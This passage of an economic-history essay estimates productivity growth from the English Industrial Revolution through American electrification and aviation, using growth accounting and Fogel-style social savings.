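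In these models, α measures how much output depends on land, and therefore how much population growth lowers wages. If α had stayed above one half, the rapid population growth after 1760 would have pushed wages down steeply. Wages rose after 1800, so a model with a constant α requires enormous productivity gains to offset the population growth. If α falls, smaller gains are enough.

Evidence that production came to depend less on land comes from rents. Labour and capital grew very quickly after 1760, so landowners could have charged much higher rents if production had still depended as heavily on land, but rents rose only modestly. From this, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that α, which measures this dependence, fell from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 in 1860.

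They attribute the fall mainly to coal and the steam engine. Energy from work animals, workers and firewood requires land for pasture, food and forests, while coal requires very little land. England and Wales used 231 petajoules of energy in 1750 and 1,835 in 1850, when coal supplied 92 percent.

Their energy figures also suggest that the change started earlier. Coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, when there were hardly any steam engines, so most of it must have heated homes and workshops. The model holds α constant until the 1760s. If land was becoming less important before then, some of the productivity growth estimated after 1600 also came from reduced dependence on land.

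Whether that escape counts as productivity growth is partly a matter of definition, as Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge. Replacing firewood with coal is a technological improvement in the ordinary sense, and if it is counted, the figure is 16 percent a decade rather than 5. The escape also had a lasting effect on growth in output per person. Their estimates imply that each 1 percent of population growth lowered wages by about 0.7 percent before 1760 and by about 0.45 percent in 1860.

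### Take-off or gradual growth

In 1960 the economist Walt Rostow described industrialisation as a "take-off", a jump to rapid growth within a few decades. Output estimates that Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published in 1962 seemed to confirm this for Britain, but in the 1980s and early 1990s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised the estimates sharply downward.

Crafts and Woltjer (2021) explain in *Growth accounting in economic history* that Deane and Cole had corrected for inflation with a price index that did not represent the whole economy. Early indexes of industrial production also gave far too much weight to cotton, a small industry that grew extremely fast, which made all of industry seem to surge.

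The newest figures are based on the national accounts that Stephen Broadberry and four co-authors published in 2015. The table shows annual growth in British GDP, with TFP growth in brackets.

| Period | Deane and Cole's output | Crafts and Harley's revision | Newest estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 1.1% (0.32%) | 1.0% (0.22%) | 1.2% (0.29%) |
| 1800–1830 | 2.7% (1.45%) | 1.9% (0.54%) | 1.6% (0.37%) |
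| 1830–1860 | 2.5% (1.01%) | 2.5% (0.83%) | 2.3% (0.71%) |

The oldest estimates show TFP growth more than quadrupling after 1800 and then falling back. The newer estimates show it rising gradually and reaching its highest rate after 1830, when the classic Industrial Revolution was ending.

The newest estimates of TFP growth average 0.54 percent a year from 1800 to 1860, almost the same as Bouscasse and colleagues' 0.5 percent. The agreement is encouraging because one method starts from output and the other from wages. But Crafts and Woltjer give land a constant weight of only 0.15, so they find modest TFP growth without any fall in land's importance. Bouscasse and colleagues reply that α can be well above land's share of income if labour is a poor substitute for land. Modest TFP growth is therefore better established than the size of land's contribution.

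Growth was low despite the famous inventions of the age because most of the economy had little to do with them. Between 1780 and 1860 the modernised industries produced 29 percent of output, and their TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year. In the remaining 71 percent, which included large, unchanged occupations such as domestic service, TFP grew by 0.3 percent a year.

Incomes provide another check, because higher productivity must result in higher real wages, profits or rents. Pol Antràs and Joachim Voth used these incomes to estimate TFP growth and broadly confirmed the Crafts–Harley view. Wages rose so slowly that the surge Deane and Cole estimated would have required a huge increase in profits and rents.

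Growth was slow by modern standards even in the later part of the Industrial Revolution. On a comparable measure, American TFP grew by 2.1 percent a year from 1950 to 1974, and by 0.9 percent in the weak years from 1974 to 1990. British output per worker grew by only 0.2 percent a year from 1760 to 1800, 0.3 percent from 1800 to 1830, and 1.1 percent from 1830 to 1860.

The Broadberry accounts are harder to reconcile with the date of 1600, because they show output per person growing slowly from 1270 onwards. Plague explains some of this growth, since it left more land for each survivor, but not all of it, because the population was back at its 1300 level by 1630. The wage and output records conflict for the late Middle Ages, when both are imperfect evidence, but they are more consistent for the period that followed. A study that combines the Broadberry accounts with data on occupations finds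 that output per worker began to rise around 1600 in farming, industry and services, just as the share of workers in farming began a long decline. Other statistical tests place the breaks near 1650 and 1830, and some models treat the whole change as part of one smooth acceleration.

### Growth that outran population

This growth differed from earlier improvements because a growing population did not use up the gains. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, calculates that output per worker rose by only 16 percent between 1770 and 1820, and real earnings by 12 percent. The population grew by 1.13 percent a year in those years, compared with 0.36 percent between 1700 and 1770. The preindustrial economy could have supported population growth of slightly under 0.5 percent a year without a fall in wages. Crafts estimates that in such an economy, the faster growth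 after 1770 would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

The Malthusian mechanism was also weaker in England than the simplest version of the theory implies. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. After a plague, the population took more than a century to recover half of its losses. Productivity growth could therefore keep wages high for a very long time. Under preindustrial conditions, steady productivity growth of 3 percent a decade would eventually have doubled the real wage before faster population growth stopped it from rising further.

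This may explain why some earlier societies, such as Song China and the Dutch Republic, prospered for generations without entering modern growth. Once productivity stopped rising, population growth would slowly have brought wages down again. In England productivity kept rising, and land mattered less and less. With α at its 1860 level, productivity growth of 6 percent a decade would eventually have raised wages 18-fold, compared with fourfold under preindustrial conditions, even if families had kept responding to income as before.

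### How little steam added before 1830

Watt patented his engine in 1769, but sixty years later it had barely affected national productivity. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, measured steam's contribution to productivity growth in two parts. The first is the increase in steam power per worker. From 1850 to 1870, horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 percent a year, and income from steam engines was 1.2 percent of national income. Multiplying these figures gives a contribution of about 0.06 percentage points a year.

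Steam power also became cheaper, which freed resources for other uses. At 1900 prices, one horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. With 9.7 million horsepower in use in 1910, the annual saving was about £38 million, or 1.8 percent of GDP. This added about 0.05 percentage points to annual growth over the 40 years. Crafts made similar estimates for railways and steamships. The table gives the combined results in percentage points of annual growth in output per worker.

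| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam accounted for less than a tenth of the already slow growth in output per worker from 1800 to 1830. Its contribution peaked between 1850 and 1870, about a century after Watt's patent, when railways accounted for more than half of it.

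Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places. Those built before Watt needed about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and Watt's needed 12.5. High-pressure engines needed only 5, but they required strong, reliable boilers, and textile mills could not use them economically until the 1840s. In a typical Lancashire mill, a horsepower cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £8.0 by 1870. Water wheels supplied as much power as steam until about 1830. In 1870, nearly half of all steam power was still in mining and cotton, while farming and most services used almost none.

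These estimates leave out spillovers, the gains that steam made possible in other industries but that engine owners weren't paid for. Spillovers were probably small before 1850, because the main textile inventions were originally designed for other kinds of power and canals had already made large industrial cities possible. After 1850, better engines may have helped factories expand and cluster together, which would make the peak higher without moving it earlier.

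The strictest view, associated with the economic historian Robert Fogel, includes only the savings from cheaper steam power and transport, because the money invested in steam would have earned the same normal return elsewhere. This reduces steam's peak contribution to about 0.21 points.

The small figures for steam also make it unlikely that steam caused most of the fall in land's importance before 1830. Coal burned for heat is a more likely cause.

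### Explanations and the date of 1600

The date when growth began is evidence against causes that came later, but it doesn't help distinguish between the many possible causes that came earlier. In the century or so before growth began, Henry VIII confiscated and sold the monasteries' land, literacy spread, foreign trade expanded, and London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670.

The date most weakens the institutional explanation that Douglass North and Barry Weingast proposed in 1989. They argued that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 laid the foundation for growth by making the Crown share power with Parliament and the courts, which protected property. In the simple model of Bouscasse and colleagues, productivity had already risen by 34 percent between 1600 and 1680. Growth did not jump after 1688, although the reforms may have helped to sustain it.

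Other institutional accounts fit better. Robert Allen argues that English farmers gained secure rights to their land over several centuries, so that by the sixteenth century they had a reason to improve it. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson propose that Atlantic trade enriched merchants, who then fought for secure property rights in the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution. In their account some growth comes before the political change, as it must if growth began around 1600. But growth did not clearly accelerate after either event, which is a problem if the new rights were supposed to matter a great deal.

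Allen's better-known explanation is that British labour was expensive and British coal was cheap, so machines that saved labour and burned coal were profitable to invent in Britain but would have lost money elsewhere. This is consistent with the date of 1600, because Allen treats high wages as a result of growth in the seventeenth century. His argument explains why growth continued and why it turned towards coal, but not what caused the original increase.

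Joel Mokyr and Deirdre McCloskey argue that growth began when people came to believe that science and reason could improve human life, and when practical knowledge began to circulate. The timing is plausible, because printing spread across Europe after 1450, books became much cheaper, and English literacy rose in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. But it is hard to say exactly when a culture of progress should have started to raise productivity. The explanation could fit growth starting in 1600, 1650 or 1700, so any one of these dates would support it only a little.

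Oded Galor and David Weil set out unified growth theory in 2000 to explain both the long stagnation and modern growth with one model. A larger population has more useful ideas, so technological progress gradually speeds up. At first the gains mostly support more people. Eventually technology changes quickly enough to make education valuable, and parents choose to have fewer children and educate them better. Population growth then slows, while the better-educated children improve technology even faster.

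England broadly followed this sequence. Productivity and population grew together for more than two centuries after 1600, and higher income coincided with smaller families only from the late nineteenth century. The theory explains the starting date less well. England had about as many people in 1300 as in 1630, but productivity grew only after 1630. Population size can explain the difference only if the relevant population was that of Europe or the world, whose ideas reached England through trade, migration and print.

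## Electricity and steady growth after 1870

The United States overtook Britain in income per person some time between about 1880 and the early twentieth century, depending on the estimate, and economists usually treat its record as the guide to modern growth at the frontier. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2015) puts American GDP per person at about 3,000 dollars in 1870 and more than 50,000 dollars in 2014, both at 2009 prices. This nearly 17-fold increase averages about 2 percent a year. Income per person fell by nearly 20 percent in the first four years of the Great Depression, the largest interruption in the series, but by 1939 it was passing its earlier peak. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) extends the series into the 2020s, and the same 2 percent trend line still fits.

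### The rate by period

The table gives Jones's averages for the growth of American income per person.

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1870–1929 | 1.76% |
| 1929–2007 | 2.23% |
| 1950–1973 | 2.50% |
| 1973–1995 | 1.82% |
| 1995–2001 | 2.55% |
| 2001–2007 | 1.72% |

Growth was about half a percentage point faster after 1929 than before. If the earlier rate had continued, income in 2007 would have been about 30 percent lower. The difference almost disappears if the series is split at 1950 instead, since growth was 2.06 percent a year from 1900 to 1950 and 2.16 percent from 1950 to 2007. Whether the rate looks constant therefore depends partly on where the series is split, but it has changed very little compared with the several-fold increases of earlier history.

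Growth was slower before 1870 than the steady 2 percent that followed. Roodman's average since 1820 is 1.7 percent, so if growth since 1870 has been 2 percent, growth from 1820 to 1870 must have been roughly 1 percent a year. Jones similarly finds growth of 1.24 percent a year from 1820 to 1900 for western Europe and the United States together, and 1.94 percent from 1900 to 2006. *Notes and Comments on Long-run Historical U.S. Economic Growth* gives 1.06 percent a year for the United States from 1790 to 1820.

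Growth in income per person has also been steadier than productivity growth. Output per hour in American private business grew by 3.3 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.6 percent from 1973 to 1995, while growth in income per person slowed much less. Part of the difference arises because the productivity figures leave out government. The rest comes from hours worked per person, which fell in the earlier period and rose in the later one as more women took paid jobs. A technology could therefore have changed productivity growth substantially without much effect on growth in income per person.

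### How electricity entered the factory

Thomas Edison introduced his light bulb in 1879 and began selling electric power in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David (1990), only 3 percent of American homes had electric light in 1899, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50 percent. David wanted to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity, and he traced much of the delay in electrification to the layout of factories.

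In a nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove every machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes how the engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and how leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, work could stop on a whole floor.

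Factories that adopted electricity early kept their shafts and belts and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw its power from a dam upriver, but its workers did the same jobs in the same places.

Some factories went further and gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. They could then shut down one department without stopping the others, and they typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a product, so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1 percent.

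The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Unit drive usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive, because each motor had to meet the peak demand of its machine, so a factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. But the factory no longer needed shafts, so engineers could place machines in the order in which materials passed through them and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

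In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports on electric driving, many of which claimed 20 to 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. Firms that had just paid for new equipment were hardly impartial, but even half that gain would be far more than cheaper power could explain. Unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, still spread slowly. Engineers were defending group drive, in which one motor runs several machines, as late as 1926, and one shoe factory in Maine used a motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

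The table combines power and productivity figures for American manufacturing from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. Both productivity indexes equal 100 in 1879.

| Year | Steam engines' share of power | Electric motors' share of power | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 78% | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
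| 1899 | 81% | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 65% | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 39% | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 16% | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electric motors supplied more than half of the power by 1919, yet output per hour had grown by only about 1.1 percent a year over the previous decade, slightly less than in the 1890s. It then grew by 5.6 percent a year during the 1920s. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for 40 years, rose by half.

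### Why the gains came in the 1920s

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find the same jump in TFP growth. Manufacturing TFP grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades and then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929.

They explain the delay mainly by the cost of replacing factories that still worked. A better layout rarely justified tearing down a serviceable building, so most owners waited until they needed a new plant. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914 to 1917, as utilities built larger power stations and linked them into regional networks. When firms invested heavily in new plants in the 1920s, they could design them around unit drive, often on a single storey. These buildings were cheaper because their walls no longer had to support heavy shafting.

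Productivity growth increased in 13 of the 14 major industry groups during the surge, which suggests a cause common to all of manufacturing. Output per unit of capital tended to rise more in industries that had electrified more of their power.

But other changes affected most factories at the time. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought more than a million people a year. After 1920, industrial wages relative to prices were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, and employers became more selective and kept their workers longer. Ford's assembly methods spread in the same decade, partly because the company willingly shared the engineering details.

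Expensive labour alone cannot explain the surge. If firms had just replaced workers with machines, output per hour would have risen while output per unit of capital fell. Instead, industries with faster growth in output per hour also tended to have faster growth in output per unit of capital. David and Wright conclude that electrification and the new labour market reinforced each other. They treat the assembly line as a smaller development within electrification, because wires suited assembly lines better than shafts did. That is reasonable, but it credits electricity with gains that another historian might attribute to Ford.

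### When productivity growth peaked

Productivity also grew unusually fast across the economy for much of the twentieth century. Robert Gordon calls this period "one big wave" and attributes it to great inventions of the late nineteenth century, such as electric power and the internal combustion engine, which took decades to spread. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) reports his 2016 estimates of annual TFP growth as 0.46 percent from 1890 to 1920, 1.89 percent from 1920 to 1970, and 0.64 percent from 1970 to 2014.

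Gordon's earlier estimates, published in 2000, divide the period into shorter intervals. The economic historian Alexander Field reproduces them in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003).

| Period | TFP growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1870–1891 | 0.39% |
| 1891–1913 | 1.14% |
| 1913–1928 | 1.42% |
| 1928–1950 | 1.90% |
| 1950–1964 | 1.47% |
| 1964–1972 | 0.89% |
| 1972–1979 | 0.16% |
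| 1979–1988 | 0.59% |
| 1988–1996 | 0.79% |

In these figures the wave builds gradually and peaks in the second quarter of the century. An independent series by Moses Abramovitz and Paul David also peaks then, at 1.54 percent a year from 1929 to 1948. The start of the wave is much less certain than its peak. Gordon's older figure for 1891–1913 is more than twice his newer one for 1890–1920, and the acceleration looks sudden only in the newer estimates.

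Field narrows the peak to the years from 1929 to 1941, which include the Great Depression. He calculates that TFP in the private economy grew by about 2.3 percent a year over that period. John Kendrick's 1961 study, the older standard source, found that growth slowed from 2.0 percent a year in the 1920s to 1.6 percent between 1929 and 1937. Field objects that 14.3 percent of the labour force was still out of work in 1937, compared with 3.2 percent in 1929. Measured productivity is usually lower when an economy runs below capacity, so comparing a boom year with a depressed one understates the growth between them.

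By 1941 unemployment had fallen to 9.9 percent, or 6 percent by another measure. By the end of that year the government had spent only 2.5 percent of what it would spend on the military from 1941 to 1945, so lessons from war production could hardly have raised productivity yet. According to a Hoover Institution review of Field's later book, output was 33 to 40 percent higher in 1941 than in 1929, with about as many people at work and about as much capital.

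Electrified factories produced only part of this growth. Field (2006), in *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years*, finds that manufacturing accounted for 83 percent of TFP growth outside farming from 1919 to 1929 but only 48 percent during the Depression. Manufacturing TFP grew half as fast as it had in the 1920s, while transport, public utilities and distribution contributed more. Field (2026), in *The Great Depression’s Hidden Economic Miracle*, still argues that the 1930s were the most technologically progressive decade of the century.

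Bakker and colleagues reject that ranking because of how Kendrick measured labour. He counted the workforce as improving when people moved into better-paid occupations, but not when people in the same occupation became better educated. Including those gains in education raises the estimated growth of labour quality for 1899 to 1941 from about 0.3 to 0.8 percent a year, which leaves less growth to attribute to TFP. They estimate that TFP grew by 1.86 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, 1.98 percent from 1948 to 1960 and 2.21 percent from 1960 to 1973.

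Their correction is persuasive, since schooling expanded greatly in those decades. It makes Field's exact ranking doubtful, but it does not show that the 1930s were a poor decade for technology. Using statistical methods, Callum Jones and colleagues also find a shift to faster TFP growth around 1930.

Bakker and colleagues also estimate that Gordon's great inventions account for just under 40 percent of TFP growth between 1899 and 1941. Their contribution rose from about 0.3 percentage points a year at the start of the century to just over 0.8 points between 1929 and 1941. David had argued that electricity also raised productivity in the industries that used it, and including such spillovers would raise the share to 55 percent in the 1930s. Construction, farming and food production sometimes made large contributions too, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a few inventions produced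 nearly all the growth.

### De Long's case for 1870

De Long dates the decisive acceleration to around 1870, half a century before the surge in American factories. In his 2022 book *Slouching Towards Utopia*, he argues that the industrial research laboratory, the large corporation and cheap global transport and communication came together at that time. Laboratories made invention regular paid work, corporations put the results into production on a large scale, and ships, railways and telegraphs carried goods and methods around the world. In his view, earlier industrial progress was slow enough for population growth to absorb most of its benefits worldwide, and technology improved fast enough to raise living standards generally only after 1870.

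There is good evidence that growth sped up in the later nineteenth century. De Long's textbook chapter *The Reality of Economic Growth* puts growth in world output per person at perhaps 0.15 percent a year from 1500 to 1800, about 1 percent from 1800 to 1900, and about 2 percent from 1900 to 2000. Century-long averages cannot show whether growth changed around 1870, but American income per person appears to have grown about twice as fast after that date as in the half-century before. Bakker and colleagues report that total factor productivity growth in Britain never exceeded 0.8 percent a year during or after the Industrial Revolution, while the United States averaged 1.3 percent from 1899 to 1941.

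Slow TFP growth after 1870 is a problem for the 1870 date. On Gordon's older estimates, TFP grew by only 0.39 percent a year from 1870 to 1891, and Field attributes American growth in the late nineteenth century mainly to added capital. De Long could reply that new ways of organising research would take decades to affect productivity, as electric motors did. That is plausible, but it would mean that the causes of faster growth appeared in 1870 and technology began to raise output faster only later.

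Electricity came too late to have started an acceleration in 1870. Factories first used electric motors in 1883, and in 1889 motors still supplied less than 1 percent of factory power. If De Long is right, electric power is better understood as an early product of organised research, which Edison helped to pioneer, and as one of the ways research later raised productivity.

### What electricity did to the growth rate

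If electricity permanently raised the growth rate, productivity growth should have increased as firms and households adopted it and stayed high after nearly all of them had. Data on income per person provide some support for this, because income grew faster on average from 1929 to 2007 than from 1870 to 1929. Productivity data provide much less support, because growth in output per hour halved after 1973, and Gordon's newer estimate of TFP growth since 1970 is close to his estimate for the years before 1920. Electricity could still have raised the growth rate permanently, but something else would have had to cancel most of the gain.

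If electricity had only a level effect, TFP growth should have risen for some decades and then fallen back, and Gordon's estimates follow that pattern. But 50 years of growth at 1.89 percent instead of 0.46 percent would leave TFP about twice as high, which is too much to credit to electricity alone. In manufacturing, Devine's figures imply that output per hour grew by 1.3 percent a year from 1889 to 1919, 5.6 percent in the 1920s, and 2.1 percent from 1929 to 1953. The fastest growth lasted about a decade, although growth afterwards was still faster than before 1919.

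Electricity may also have kept growth from falling. Jones raises this possibility for great inventions in general, as one explanation of why none of them seems to have changed the 2 percent growth rate. Electricity would then have added more to growth as older technologies added less, keeping the rate steady. Britain's railways, for example, added much less to growth after 1870 than in the 20 years before.

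The American figures before the Second World War do not show other sources of growth weakening. Subtracting the great inventions from Bakker and colleagues' totals leaves TFP growth of about 1 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, compared with an average of about 0.8 percent from 1899 to 1941. Productivity growth slowed after 1973, long after factories had finished electrifying, but that would happen whether electricity had given growth a temporary boost or had replaced fading technologies. Distinguishing the two would require knowing whether TFP growth without electricity would have stayed near its earlier rate between 1920 and 1970, as a temporary boost implies, or fallen below it, as replacement implies.

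## Aviation

Aviation transformed long-distance travel but left most other work much as it was, so economists can estimate roughly how much it added to national output. They struggle to do the same for electric motors, which changed so many industries that their effect is hard to separate from everything else that happened in the 1920s.

### Speed and cost

In 1951 the fastest scheduled trip between New York and Los Angeles took 10 hours and 20 minutes, including a stop in Chicago. *The Creation and Diffusion of Knowledge* (Pauly and Stipanicic, 2024) reconstructs such times from old airline timetables. Its speeds in the table are averages for the fastest non-stop flights on each route, excluding take-off and landing time.

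| Year | Average speed in flight | New York–Los Angeles | Aircraft on that route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 412 km/h | 10 h 20 min | Douglas DC-6 (propeller) |
| 1956 | 453 km/h | 8 h 30 min | Douglas DC-7 (propeller) |
| 1961 | 758 km/h | 5 h 15 min | Boeing 707 (jet) |
| 1966 | 876 km/h | 5 h 10 min | Boeing 707 (jet) |

Part of the gain before 1956 came when regulators raised the limit on crews' daily flying time from eight hours to ten on transcontinental routes, which allowed the DC-7 to cross the country without stopping. The larger gain came from jets. The Comet, a British jet, carried paying passengers from London to Johannesburg in 1952, but metal fatigue caused a series of accidents, and jet travel became common only after the Boeing 707 entered service in late 1958.

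Travel time fell most on long trips. From 1951 to 1966, travel time between cities more than 2,000 km apart fell by 41 percent on average, but the flight from New York to Boston became only 13 minutes shorter, because take-off and landing took about half an hour in any aircraft.

Cruising speed then stopped rising. The 707 could cruise at about 1,000 km/h, and most airliners today cruise at 850 to 900. Drag increases steeply near the speed of sound, so going faster burns far more fuel. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it was too expensive for most travellers, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it.

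The price of flying kept falling after flights stopped getting faster. In the United States, airlines' domestic revenue per passenger-mile (one person travelling one mile) was 7.0 cents in 1960 and 18.6 cents in 1999, based on revenue from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Air Carrier Profile* and distances from its *U.S. Passenger-Miles* and *Passenger-Miles*. Consumer prices rose about 5.6-fold over the same period, so the real price fell by roughly half. It fell by 28 percent in the 1960s, while jets were replacing propeller aircraft and the government still controlled fares.

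### Fogel's social saving

Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, argued that the value of the railway depended on how much cheaper it was than canal transport. Before the 1960s most historians thought railways had been indispensable to American growth, citing how completely trains had displaced canals. Fogel objected that this proved very little, because if trains and canal boats offered nearly the same service, shippers would have switched to trains even if the trains were only slightly cheaper.

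He therefore compared the actual cost of moving goods in 1890 with the cost of moving the same goods between the same places without railways. The difference is the social saving:

social saving = (cost per unit without the technology − cost per unit with it) × quantity after adoption

If a million people pay 8 dollars for something that would otherwise cost them 10, the social saving is 2 million dollars. Leunig (2010) explains in *Social Savings* that the saving as a share of national income equals the industry's total factor productivity (TFP) gain multiplied by its share of GDP, which connects the method to growth accounting.

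Fogel estimated in his 1964 book that railway freight saved at most 4.7 percent of American output in 1890. Spread over the 60 years since the first American lines, that comes to less than 0.08 percentage points of growth a year. Fogel deliberately overestimated the saving by assuming that people would have shipped just as much at the higher cost of transport without railways. An overestimate was safe because he wanted to show that railways were not indispensable.

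The result depends heavily on the assumed alternative. If the only substitute had been horse-drawn wagons, the saving would have exceeded a third of national income. Fogel used detailed maps to show that engineers could have dug another 5,000 miles of worthwhile canals. Albert Fishlow used the same method but got about twice Fogel's figure for 1890. Estimates for Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals, range from about 20 to 40 percent of national income.

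Fogel's figure leaves out passengers, who gain mainly by saving time. *Time is money* (Leunig, 2006) values the time that British rail passengers saved in 1912 at more than 10 percent of national income. The saving was large because the alternatives were coaches and walking.

### The saving from American air travel in 2019

The same method works for domestic flights in the United States. The monthly figures in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Revenue Passenger Miles for U.S. Air Carrier Domestic, Scheduled Passenger Flights* add up to 752.9 billion passenger-miles in 2019, the last year before the pandemic. TripInfo (2021), reprinting another bureau table, gives 811.6 million domestic passengers, so the average flight was about 930 miles.

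At the 1966 average speed, which is still about right, such a flight takes 2.2 hours including take-off and landing. If getting to and from the airports and waiting there adds 3 hours, the whole trip takes 5.2 hours. If everyone would otherwise have made the same trip by car, averaging 60 miles an hour without stopping overnight, the drive would have taken 15.5 hours. On these assumptions, flying saves 10.3 hours per passenger, or 8.33 billion hours in all.

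*Treatment of Time*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, values an hour saved at 36.10 dollars for air travellers on personal trips and 63.20 dollars for those on business. The average is 47.10 dollars at 2015 prices, or about 51 dollars at 2019 prices. The hours saved were therefore worth about 425 billion dollars, or 2.0 percent of a GDP of roughly 21.5 trillion. This assumes that driving and flying cost the traveller the same.

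As with railways, the estimated benefit of aircraft depends heavily on what people would have used instead. Without aircraft, the United States might have built fast trains, much as in Fogel's analysis it would have dug more canals without railways. The table assumes that such trains average 100 miles an hour and that passengers need 2 hours to get to and from stations. The last row keeps aircraft but replaces jets with the propeller airliners of 1956.

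| Alternative to the jet | Hours for the average trip | Hours saved by jet | Saving as share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 15.5 | 10.3 | 2.0% |
| Fast train | 11.3 | 6.1 | 1.2% |
| Propeller airliner | 6.8 | 1.6 | 0.3% |

The jet engine by itself therefore saved little time at the national scale, despite nearly doubling the speed of flight. Passengers spend more than half of the 5.2 hours on the ground, so the airport is a weak link, a step that limits the whole trip however fast the other steps become. The Boeing 737 also cost less to run than earlier aircraft, and Leunig's rough estimate of that gain is about 0.2 percent of GDP.

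The 2.0 percent is probably too high even if the car is the right alternative, because many people would not have travelled at all without planes. Leunig gives a formula for correcting this. If demand falls in proportion as the cost of a trip rises, and the cost is three times as high without the technology, the real benefit is about 55 percent of the social saving, which would reduce aviation's figure to 1.1 percent. The uncorrected figure also depends on the value of travellers' time. It is 1.6 to 2.4 percent using the FAA's range for air travellers, and about 0.9 percent using its much lower value for people on long road trips, $20.40 an hour.

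The calculation leaves out international flights, and adding them would make it less credible. American airlines carried 115.5 million international passengers in 2019. Those who crossed oceans saved days rather than hours, but most of them would have stayed at home if the alternative had been a ship. Fogel had the same problem with remote farms, where sending crops by wagon could cost more than the crops were worth.

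### The addition to annual growth

The saving from aviation grew to 2.0 percent of GDP over many decades. A simple way to estimate when it grew is to assume that flying always saved the same time per mile and that the value of an hour rose in line with output per person. The saving as a share of GDP then rises in proportion to the miles the average American flies.

| Year | Domestic air miles per person | Saving as share of GDP | Addition to annual growth since the previous row |
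|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 170 | 0.15% | – |
| 1970 | 530 | 0.46% | 0.03 points |
| 1980 | 900 | 0.78% | 0.03 points |
| 1990 | 1,390 | 1.19% | 0.04 points |
| 2000 | 1,770 | 1.52% | 0.03 points |
| 2019 | 2,290 | 1.98% | 0.02 points |

Even at its peak, in the 1980s, air travel added only about 0.04 percentage points a year to growth. Cheaper fares added an estimated 0.01 to 0.02 points a year more, given that the real price per mile fell by about 1.9 percent a year from 1960 to 1999 and domestic airline revenue grew from about 0.4 to 0.9 percent of GDP.

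Nobody could detect an effect of this size in the national accounts. Splitting the American income series at 1950 instead of 1929 changes the difference between earlier and later growth by far more than aviation's whole contribution. Nearly half of the time saved goes to people on personal trips, so it would not appear in GDP.

The direct gain also looks like a level effect. Once Americans stop flying more and aircraft stop improving, travellers will still save the same hours every year, but aviation will no longer add to growth. Growth in domestic passenger-miles has already slowed from about 13 percent a year in the 1960s to less than 1 percent a year from 2019 to 2025.

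### Jets and the spread of ideas

The social saving includes only what travellers gain. If an engineer flies to another city, learns a technique there and improves on it, the calculation includes the hours she saved by flying but not the benefit to other firms that later copy her improvement.

Paul David made a related objection to Fogel in 1969. He argued that the full benefit of railways might be ten times the social saving if cheap transport allowed other industries to produce on a larger scale at lower cost. Leunig accepts the principle but points out that David named no industries where this happened. If aviation's benefits were ten times as large as the table suggests, they would have added about 0.4 points a year in the 1980s, when productivity was growing slowly.

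Pauly and Stipanicic looked for wider effects in patents, which cite the earlier patents they build on. They combined timetables from six airlines for 1951, 1956, 1961 and 1966 with American corporate patents filed between 1949 and 1968. They tested whether citations between two research establishments increased more when the travel time between them fell further.

Airlines might have put their first jets on routes where business ties were already growing, which would make jets look more useful than they were. To address this, Pauly and Stipanicic also calculated artificial travel times, in which routes stay as they were in 1951 and every flight in a given year uses an aircraft of average speed. The results barely changed, and they also held after accounting for better highways, telephone connections and changes in fares. Freight is not a plausible explanation either, because aircraft carried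 less than 0.1 percent of American goods traffic in 1964.

Faster travel raised citations by 2.4 percent on average, and by 6.9 percent between places more than 2,000 km apart. It accounted for about a third of the total increase in citations over such distances (30 percent in a later version of *The Creation and Diffusion of Knowledge*).

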